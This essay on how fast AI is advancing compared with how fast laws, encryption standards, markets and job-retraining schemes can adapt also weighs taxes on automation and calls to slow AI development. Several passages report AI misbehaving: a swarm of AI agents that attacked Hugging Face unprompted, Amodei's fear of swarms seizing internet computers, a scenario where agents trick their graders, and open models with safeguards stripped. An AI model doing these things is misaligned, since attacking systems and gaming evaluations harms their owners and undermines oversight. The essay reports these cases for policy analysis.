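Even people who accept the forecast might doubt that governments should act on it now. A law on the rights of digital minds written today could protect the wrong things, because legislators would know very little about those minds. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, warns about the drawbacks of extraordinary government action. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, although the need for enriched uranium to make bombs gave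 governments an advantage. These are good arguments against sweeping controls on AI, but much weaker ones against smaller preparations such as teaching officials how AI works.

### Twenty doublings

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff, were due to apply from August 2026. But the standards and guidelines that companies needed weren't ready, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, Baker Botts, reports that the EU therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

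The first of these dates falls about 80 months after the proposal. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months throughout that period, it would double 20 times, or grow about a millionfold, before the main duties applied.

This shows how badly the two timetables match, but it exaggerates the change in AI. For much of the period, horizons doubled only about every seven months. That rate would produce 11 doublings, or about a 2,000-fold increase.

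Neither figure measures harm. A rule that employers must check their hiring software for bias may work just as well when the software can do longer tasks. But it could fail after a much smaller advance, for example if it covered only software that sorts applications and an AI agent started finding candidates itself. Other parts of the Act apply earlier than the high-risk duties, so Europe has not gone 80 months without rules.

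The EU can pass laws faster when they change less. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, according to a timeline in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, about seven months later. The law also bans certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes. Still, even if a law took only two years to pass, a horizon that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold in that time, so legislators can't rely on speed alone. They could write rules about outcomes, such as biased hiring, which may last longer than rules about a particular kind of software.

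A government can also save time by skipping the usual steps. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically increase cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. An essay in Lawfare criticises American officials for reviewing powerful models under unknown standards and contested legal authority. It argues that passing such a review may depend as much on a company's relations with the government as on safety.

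### One threat, several deadlines

Institutions can take very different amounts of time to do the same job. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers too. Many organisations were already switching to the new standards, on the following timetables.

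| Who has to switch | Target | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029 | Up to 3 years |
| US federal government | 2030 (previously 2035) | Up to 4 years |
| Large British organisations | 2035 | Up to 9 years |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the American government's and Google's dates, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the British one. Some older equipment has its encryption built into the hardware, so owners may have to replace the whole device. Attackers are already copying encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If a hospital switches after its patient records have been copied, the switch won't protect those copies, even though the records should stay private for decades.

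The new standards may not last either. In the same week, Anthropic published an AI-assisted method that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of them. A group of 21 leading cryptographers said the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. But it is one reason the American advisory recommends making encryption easy to replace. If organisations can't predict which method will fail next, the best preparation is to be able to replace any of them quickly.

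### The adaptation buffer

Slow adoption doesn't hold attackers back, but they usually have to wait until they can get a good enough model. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading laboratory and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

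Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the buffer can't last because the cost of any given capability falls quickly. The best model costs more to train each year, but last year's performance gets cheaper. According to Forethought's paper, running GPT-3.5 in late 2022 cost $20 per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents for the same number.

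Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually, anyone with a large enough plot of land would have enough uranium in the soil, and a government that wanted to prevent bombs would have to watch all of these landowners. She thinks that trying to permanently prevent a dangerous AI capability from spreading would be similarly intrusive and would fail anyway.

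She would rather use the delay to train the people who run power grids and water systems, build better defensive software, and plan how to recover from an attack. Governments and companies can lengthen the delay by postponing wide release or predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm a given AI capability causes at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as more developers can build advanced AI.

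### How long is the buffer now?

For most purposes, the buffer ends when somebody publishes an open-weight model with the capability, because anyone can download the model and its developer can't enforce safeguards afterwards. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

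Open models have recently been a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by counting back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

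*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3. The two used different tests, so comparing their figures doesn't show that the lag has started growing again.

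These estimates start from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. In that case, the full buffer is longer than the measured lag, but only people who know about the private model can use the extra time. Of the deadlines for changing encryption, only the AI companies' own would fit into a seven-month buffer.

Early access seems to help defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. A study described by Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* compared these firms with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. The gain was about 40% in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which is probably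 the fairer test. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have been better than others at using the model.

Disclosing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. In October, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cites a report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

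Shortly before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. He said that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. He largely kept this view afterward, but he was nervous about it and thought "fine" might understate the cost of fixing so much software.

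He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to attract visitors. This is a good reason to doubt that an open model would cause immediate disaster. But criminals also need time to learn new tools, so a month or two without disaster is weak evidence about what happens later.

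AI tools for breaking into computer networks are already cheap. Mediafax reports tests by the company Vals in which AI models broke into simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals at $2 to $3 an attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81% at $17 to $46. Defenders can use the cheaper model too, but an attacker has to find only one weakness.

Faster progress could shorten the buffer even if open models got no closer to the leaders in capability. According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag corresponded to an average of 8 points on its capabilities index. If the leaders improved twice as fast and open models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would be two months. Toner says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive together within a few years.

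### Who holds the lead?

A longer buffer gives defenders more time, but it also leaves the most capable AI in fewer hands for longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever controls superintelligent AI could seize power before anyone could stop them. Elections and court cases take months or years, and they work only if the person who abused power can still be removed. Rulers have also needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to carry out their orders. If AI could do that work, this check might disappear before anyone built a replacement.

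A lead matters more when progress is faster. If capabilities double every four months, a company with a three-month lead is less than one doubling ahead, but if they double every month, the same lead makes its AI eight times as capable as its nearest rival's. The small gap of a few months between leading developers today is therefore weak protection against concentrated power if progress accelerates sharply. Turning a lead in software into control of a country would still take time, especially while people do most of the work of soldiers and officials.

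The same reasoning applies between countries. Forethought's paper suggests that if robots could build factories that made more robots, industrial output might double every few years or even months. Suppose one country starts with half as much industry as another, but its industry doubles every year while the other's doubles every two years. The first country would catch up after two years and have 16 times as much industry after ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that authoritarian governments could grow faster because they can ignore environmental rules or force people to save more. That isn't certain, since democracies might attract more investment or be better at inventing things.

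The encryption discovery was a mild example of concentrated power. For a time, two companies and the American government knew about weaknesses in encryption that other people relied on, and they decided together what to disclose. Anthropic says it and OpenAI reported the weaknesses promptly and restricted access to them, which seems responsible. But the companies are keeping the exact timeline secret, so outsiders can't check how long the public went without a warning.

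To keep power from concentrating, MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres across democratic countries and let many parties use the best AI. Wider access makes it harder to keep a dangerous capability from attackers, but narrow access can leave defenders without help. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company defended itself with open models because it couldn't get capable enough closed ones, according to an executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Giving vetted defenders early access is a compromise, but somebody still has to choose them, and a small hospital may need the help more than a large bank.

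### Can institutions use AI to keep up?

AI can speed up government work as well as create more of it. It could draft technical standards like those whose delay held up Europe's rules for high-risk AI, or summarise thousands of responses to a public consultation. It could also help negotiators find terms that both sides would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build such tools before they are needed. They think superintelligent advisers could help a great deal, but that the speed of decisions would still be limited by how fast people can think and how often institutions meet.

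Some delays are meant to protect people. The 15 days' notice before an American vaccine meeting gives critics time to read the evidence and prepare objections. With AI they might need only five days, but shortening the notice would require a rule change and would put critics without good AI at a disadvantage.

AI may also speed up some parts of government more than others. A president can act on an AI adviser's suggestion the same afternoon, while a legislature has to debate and vote, and a court has to hear both sides. If only the president's office gets the best tools, AI could make the government faster but harder to hold to account. To avoid that, legislators, auditors and judges would need the tools at the same time as the president.

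## What can go wrong if progress levels off?

A plateau would give legislatures and regulators time to catch up with AI. But firms would keep adopting existing AI, and investors who had counted on much faster growth could lose a great deal of money. Progress might also resume suddenly, after governments had stopped preparing for it.

### Job losses would continue

Firms use only part of what AI can already do. Suppose capabilities had stopped rising in October 2026, when 24% of American firms used AI, and adoption had continued along the logistic curve that roughly fits the previous year. Half of firms would use AI by early 2029, and 90% by late 2033. If job losses followed the same curve, annual losses would keep rising for about two and a half years after progress stopped, and about three quarters of the total would come after that stop. This is a crude guide, because a firm can adopt AI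 without dismissing anyone.

A plateau limits how many jobs AI can eventually do, but not how quickly firms adopt it. The hypothetical country described earlier can move 2% of its workers into new jobs each year. At this speed of adoption, job losses there would peak at about 3.5% of workers a year if AI could eventually do 30% of jobs, and people would have to queue for retraining. If AI levelled off when it could do 15% of jobs, losses would peak at about 1.8% and there would be no queue.

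If progress levels off, companies might adopt AI faster. An insurer that expects a much better model next year has a reason to put off rebuilding its claims department, and that reason disappears once models stop improving. AI companies would also have more to gain from selling their existing models. In a column for Mint, a former governor of India's central bank writes that the cost of training models already puts AI companies under pressure to show revenue. He gives the example of Ode, a joint venture that Anthropic launched to place its engineers in non-technology companies. But some employers won't leave AI unsupervised until it makes far fewer mistakes, and if that never happens, their staff will keep their jobs.

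### One plateau, two endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, describes a plateau in one of its five scenarios. AI companies run short of good data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the task. Progress has nearly stopped by late 2026 in the scenario, though in reality it had not. Companies turn to small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops. In early 2027, the leading developer gambles on a last training run with five times the computing power used for any public model.

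In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but people keep using the AI they have. Doctors learn to cross-check its diagnoses, and most people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Officials treat it as an isolated success, but four months later another company releases an open-weight model that is about as good. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and hackers are using it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

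The scenario adds that people living through a plateau can't tell how long it will last. Everyone has the same information in early 2027, and preparations that look wasteful in one ending are badly needed in the other. The scenario is a weaker guide to jobs. "A bright winter" simply assumes that creative workers mostly work alongside AI, and the stock market crash does ordinary households little visible harm. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is less reassuring in its general conclusions, where it warns that wide adoption of current AI could by itself change the nature of work.

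### When the investment doesn't pay

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were on track to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI data centres, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* puts the expected total for 2027 at more than $1.04 trillion. The companies can no longer pay for all of this from what they earn. Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* reports that Amazon, Meta and Alphabet all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, Amazon by nearly $35 billion.

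The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, have borrowed to fill the gap. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects them to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Hyperscalers now account for 10% of the world's new bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to the Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

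A slowdown in AI investment could hurt the economy even if spending never fell. Colliander (2026), in *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta*, reports a July forecast by the bank UBS that hyperscalers' investment would grow by 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. Investment would still reach a record in 2028, but the annual increase, which is what economic growth depends on, would shrink from about $290 billion in 2026 to $50 billion in 2028. According to NDTV Profit, the broker Jefferies credits AI investment with 1.39 percentage points of the American economy's 2.1% growth in the year to September 2026. That contribution would disappear if investment stopped rising.

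Countries that export chips would share the loss. Technology accounted for about 75% of Singapore's growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026).

Losses could also spread through the deals that AI companies make with each other. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which promises to buy $15 billion of its chips. If the AI company can't find enough customers, the chip maker loses both its investment and its orders. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counts 14 such circular deals since 2023, in which about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt were exchanged for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Losses from these deals could also reach people outside the companies involved.

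- **Lenders.** The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) points out that it measures obligations rather than losses. Companies often borrow through separate firms set up for a single project, so it can be hard to see who would bear a loss. Private funds that lend to companies have also promised credit on demand. If many borrowers drew on it at once, the funds could run short of cash and cut lending to companies that had nothing to do with AI.
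- **Pensions.** A fall in share prices would reduce people's retirement savings. Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers now hold more assets that are hard to sell and rely more on the same asset managers, so many of them might have to sell at the same time.
- **Public budgets.** Governments would collect less tax from profits and wages while more people claimed benefits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that rising public debt leaves them less able to respond to a shock.

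The Bank thinks AI companies' borrowing may be pushing up interest rates for everyone, so governments might be able to borrow more cheaply if the boom ended. In a severe crash, however, investors might sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares, which would raise governments' borrowing costs.

Markets had a partial test in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq share index fell by 13.6% in about three weeks from 29 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Scandal, Bubble Fears, And A Nearly 14% Drop In Nasdaq* (2026). Trouble at Nvidia, including an official investigation of its accounts, contributed to the fall. The Bank of England found limited damage to other markets. AI capabilities were still rising quickly at the time, so investors can lose money without a plateau. The IMF also sees growing evidence that capable AI may need less investment than expected, which would be bad for data centre owners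 but not for progress.

Workers would fare worst if a plateau set off a recession while firms kept replacing staff with AI. People who are laid off lose more lifetime earnings when unemployment is high, so a plateau could harm each displaced worker more than continued progress would, even if AI displaced fewer people.

### Complacency and overhang

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that a plateau would make politicians complacent just as the risks were building up. With few new dangers in the news, they would be less willing to regulate, and companies would press them to drop existing safeguards to restart progress. People who had predicted disaster would lose credibility, so politicians might ignore their next warning even if it was right.

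During a plateau, Leicht expects computing power to keep getting cheaper, and energy supplies and the pool of skilled people to keep growing. A new method could draw on all of this at once, and progress would jump. Adoption can also create an overhang. When ChatGPT came out, few people depended on it, so its early weaknesses did little damage. After a plateau, firms would already have connected AI to their records and customers, so they could switch to a much more capable model almost immediately, before anyone had found its faults.

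The political half of the argument is plausible, but Leicht reasons from incentives and gives no past case in which safeguards were dropped during a plateau. Safeguards can also be delayed without a plateau, as when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI while capabilities were rising fast.

The prediction about resources depends on why progress stopped. If researchers lacked a key idea but investors kept paying, chips would pile up. But if investors lost patience, which seems likely after a few years without progress, several inputs would grow much more slowly.

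| Input | What would probably happen if investment fell |
|---|---|
| Chips in data centres | Existing orders would arrive, then growth would slow. Failed companies' chips would be cheap to rent. |
| Computing power per dollar | It would keep improving, but more slowly if chip makers earned less from AI. |
| Electricity | Builders would finish many of the plants they had started and cancel some later ones. |
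| Ideas | Researchers would keep what they had learned but run fewer large experiments. |
| AI built into firms' systems | It would keep growing as long as AI saved firms money. |

A crash in investment would therefore make the overhang of chips smaller. Even with steady spending, the overhang might be modest. If computing power per dollar improved by 40% a year during a five-year plateau, the same money would buy about five times as much by the end. On the estimate that ten times the computing power adds 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, that would add 11 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate. Leicht imagines computing power becoming 100 times cheaper, which would equal two years of progress but take almost 14 years at 40% a year. A larger jump is possible if a new method makes far better use of chips than current ones do, but cheaper chips alone wouldn't cause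 it.

The overhang in adoption is harder to dismiss because it could happen without an investment boom. It would also shorten the delay that protects workers today. An insurer might take five years to connect its first AI system to its records but only five weeks to replace that system with a better one, so its staff would have hardly any warning of the second change.

Leicht recommends that governments give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow AI closely, and that advocates admit in advance that progress might pause. Trained officials would be useful however fast AI progresses, but a rule justified only by a forecast of rapid progress would be hard to defend in the third year of a plateau.

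### Less money to share

If AI stopped improving, it would probably add less to economic growth, and governments would have less to spend on old people and displaced workers. The OECD projects that by 2060 the cost of ageing will rise by roughly 6% of GDP. That equals about three years' growth at 2% a year, the economists' median forecast for 2050 if AI progress is slow, but less than two years' growth at 3.5%, their forecast if progress is rapid.

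An ageing country could still get richer after AI progress levels off, but its government would have to persuade people to pay more tax out of smaller pay rises. Faster growth wouldn't automatically solve this. If pensions and nurses' pay rise in line with other wages, the cost of ageing grows with the economy.

Compensating displaced workers could be harder if progress levels off when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are, because replacing them might not create enough new wealth to make up their losses. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a firm that replaces a $100 worker with $30 of AI saves $70, just enough to make up her loss. If AI levelled off while the same job still cost $70, the firm would still replace her but save only $30, and even taxing away all of that saving would not make up her loss. Developers might still cut AI's running costs during a plateau, as they do in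 the scenario by Özcan and colleagues, which would increase the firm's saving.

### What a plateau gives

People choosing what to learn may gain the most from a plateau. While AI is improving quickly, nobody who starts a two-year course can be sure its skills will still be worth paying for at the end. If capabilities stood still, colleges could find out which work AI did badly and teach that, and AI would not catch up while students were retraining.

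Organisations would also learn from using AI systems. A hospital could follow the same system for several years, discover which patients it misdiagnoses and train doctors to catch those errors. Courts could settle who pays for its mistakes. When a new model comes out every few months, evidence about the old one is often out of date by the time anyone has collected it.

Existing dangerous capabilities would keep spreading. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they might soon catch up if the closed ones stopped improving. But attackers would stop gaining new abilities from better models, and defenders would have more time to fix the weaknesses that existing AI can find. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it, more than double the share in 2021.

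All these benefits grow with the length of the plateau. A one-year pause would barely give people time to recognise it, let alone finish a course.

### The data-centre slowdown of late 2026

By late 2026, data-centre construction was under financial, practical and political pressure. The Bank of England reported that some private lenders had become choosier about AI projects. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 might slip to 2027 or later because of power shortages and other problems. Many American politicians also wanted to pause approvals of new sites.

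The former central banker writing in Mint welcomes such a pause because it would give society more time to adapt. He expects that if computing power is scarcer, investors will make AI companies use less of it to develop models. AI would cost more to use, so employers would have less reason to replace staff, and regulation could catch up.

Even if construction slows, better algorithms alone might keep capabilities rising at a little under half their present speed. Higher prices would protect only some jobs. Suppose the price of AI doubled. An employer who could replace a $100 job for $70 at today's prices would keep the worker, because the AI would now cost $140. An employer who could replace it for $30 today would pay $60 and still save $40. This might be a good way to divide work between people and AI, because the protected jobs are those whose automation would create the least wealth to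 share.

AI companies short of computing power might also move it from research to paying customers, which would slow progress in capabilities but could speed up adoption. The columnist says supplies of chips and memory would catch up with demand and counts this as a benefit, though Leicht worries about an overhang of cheap chips waiting for new data centres.

A sudden pause could also cause some of the financial losses. Singh reports that Meta has committed to $825 billion of future spending and Alphabet to more than $1 trillion. If local governments stopped approving data center sites, the companies might have to pay for chips they had nowhere to plug in.

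## Should the pace be slowed, and what should any extra time be used for?

Blocking data centres is a crude way to gain time, because it affects research, adoption and investors at once. A government could instead slow adoption, so that firms take longer to replace workers with AI they can already buy, or slow development, so that the best AI systems improve less quickly. These policies need separate justifications, because slower adoption wouldn't stop attackers, and slower development would do little for workers in the next few years.

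### Workers who can't borrow

A government that wants more equality has a reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give another reason, which would apply even to a government that didn't care about equality. This second reason depends on how hard it is for displaced workers to borrow.

Suppose AI takes over a clerk's job. Her income falls, then recovers over several years as she retrains and finds other work. She would like to borrow in the meantime, but banks rarely lend to people between jobs, so she has to cut her spending. A dollar this year is therefore worth far more to her than a dollar in ten years.

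The clerk's employer compares present and future income at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who have enough cash. Suppose faster automation costs the clerk $1,000 this year and brings her $1,600 in ten years. At an interest rate of 4%, the $1,600 is worth about $1,080 today, so the change looks worthwhile. But if she is so short of cash that she would gladly borrow at 10%, it is worth only about $620 to her. Firms that ignore this difference between the market rate and their workers' own rates automate too fast.

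Beraja and Zorzi fitted a detailed version of their model to American wages since 1980. In the model, firms complete half of the automation in 16 years without a tax on automation, and in 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25, because it is no longer needed once workers have changed jobs.

The benefits are small. Workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of a permanent 0.80% rise in consumption, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Other workers lose 0.19%, new generations lose 0.08%, and the overall gain is 0.20%. In the simpler version of the model, the government can combine the tax with labour-market programmes so that nobody loses, but in the detailed version some people do.

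Beraja and Zorzi still argue for slowing automation in the published version, but their earlier estimates of the benefit were much larger. Their working paper (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) put the gain at 4%, twenty times the published figure. A news article by Olson (2022) reported their view that the speed of automation should be cut in half, whereas the published version cuts it by about a quarter. For comparison, Levy Yeyati's best speed is 60% below his illustrative market speed.

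Instead of taxing automation, the government could top up displaced workers' wages. To help them as much as the tax does, it would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000, or $200 billion in total if automation displaced 10 million people. Beraja and Zorzi say the total cost would be orders of magnitude above the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

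### Taxes that fade away

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) also favours a temporary tax, but to help workers whose wages fall rather than to correct an inefficiency. In its model, a new technology lowers wages in some kinds of work, and people leave that work at a steady rate. Everyone earns more in the long run, but a tax on using the technology holds wages up while many people are still in the old jobs.

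The best tax rate adds up one term for each group of workers:

(the group's total pay / spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to the group) × (percentage fall in the group's pay when use of the technology rises by 1%)

Suppose the people still in disrupted jobs earn twice what firms spend on the technology. Suppose also that a dollar does 20% more good for them than for the average person, and that their pay falls by 0.2% when use of the technology rises by 1%. Their term in the tax formula is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. Workers who gain from the technology add a little more to the tax. A dollar does less good for them than for the average person and their pay rises, so both factors change sign and their product stays positive. As people leave the disrupted jobs, the terms shrink towards zero.

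Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to two past changes.

| | Automation of routine jobs, from 1985 | Chinese imports, from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who move to other work each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Their welfare loss without a tax | 1% to 3% | 9.5% to 12% |
| Best tax in roughly the first ten years | 7.5% to 10% | 5% to 10% |
| Earliest year in which the tax falls to 1% | 2020 | 2005 |
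| Result for affected workers with the tax | No loss, or a gain of up to 1% | Loss of just under 9% or less |

The tax works well for routine jobs but badly for the China shock, where it leaves a small group (1.6% of the workforce) with most of a very large loss. Paying such people directly would be better, as Lehr and Restrepo accept, but governments struggle to find them. The pair cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of pay American workers lost to trade.

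Workers changed jobs very slowly in both cases. If 2.7% moved each year and none retired, half would still be in their old work after 26 years. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% within two years from 1990. They estimate that about 3% of the affected workers moved each year, and that such a sudden cut would have been justified only if 20% had.

They also find that slower technological progress would not have helped in either American case, even without a tax. To see why a tax is better, suppose one firm can use AI to do a $100 job for $98 and another can do it for $30. A 5% tax raises the first firm's cost to $102.90, so it keeps its worker, and the economy gives up a saving of only $2. The second firm still automates and pays $1.50 to the government, which can share it out. If slower progress made AI 5% more expensive instead, both firms would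 make the same choices, but the extra $1.50 would go to computing and electricity instead of the government.

### Would the taxes work for AI?

The reasons for a temporary tax may well apply to AI, but the tax rates don't. Lehr and Restrepo assume that machines came to do routine work about 30% more cheaply by 2007. A 10% tax takes away nearly a quarter of that saving. If AI did a $100 job for $30, the same tax would raise the cost to $33, which would change few employers' decisions.

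The cost of running AI is also falling fast. If it drops by 30% a year, as Chen estimates, the decline cancels a 7% tax in about ten weeks. A tax might have to be far higher to slow adoption. In the ten-firm example by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the right tax was $31.50 on a job that AI did for $30.

Both models of temporary taxes also assume that displaced workers can move into other work. The clerk wants to borrow because she expects her pay to recover. If AI took over her new work too, she would have no higher future income to borrow against, and the efficiency argument would mostly disappear, even though she would need more help. In Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, each new generation starts out in work that the technology hasn't disrupted, but AI seems to have hurt young workers first.

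A new tax would also be hard to collect, since a company could run the AI in another country. Removing tax breaks for automation is easier. Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing that American taxes favour automation, and note that South Korea has reduced its tax credits for investing in it.

### The calls to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

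He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He called this "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter that the essay links to.

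Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous AI might behave. He believes today's models reveal a great deal, so "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, align models with human values, work out what happens inside them, and test them for longer.

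Amodei includes economic disruption among AI's risks, but his two reasons for slowing down both concern control over AI systems, not jobs. He also says that society needs more time to deliberate, which is the part of his case closest to the needs of workers and legislators. His argument is compatible with Lehr and Restrepo's finding because their model includes lost wages but no risk of catastrophe.

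### What companies and governments have done

The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit independent evaluators too, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI.

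By the end of November there had been some movement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that evaluators have started work at Anthropic. He adds that the White House has encouraged similar steps through a voluntary accord with AI companies, and has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, and asks for laws based on five principles:

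- companies assess the risks of their models
- independent testers and auditors check the models
- outside evaluators work inside the companies
- a speed limit prevents AI from building its successors without people
- companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety research. It has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

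In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year Amodei wants.

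The real delay would be shorter than the wait, because research continues in the meantime. If a new model would double the speed of research, 14 days with the old model achieve as much as seven days with the new one, so the company loses only a week. On that assumption, using the longer waits for six generations of models would gain six to nine months.

Some politicians want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

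### The case against slowing down

Amodei's own essay contains one of the best arguments against delay. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short slowdown could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented.

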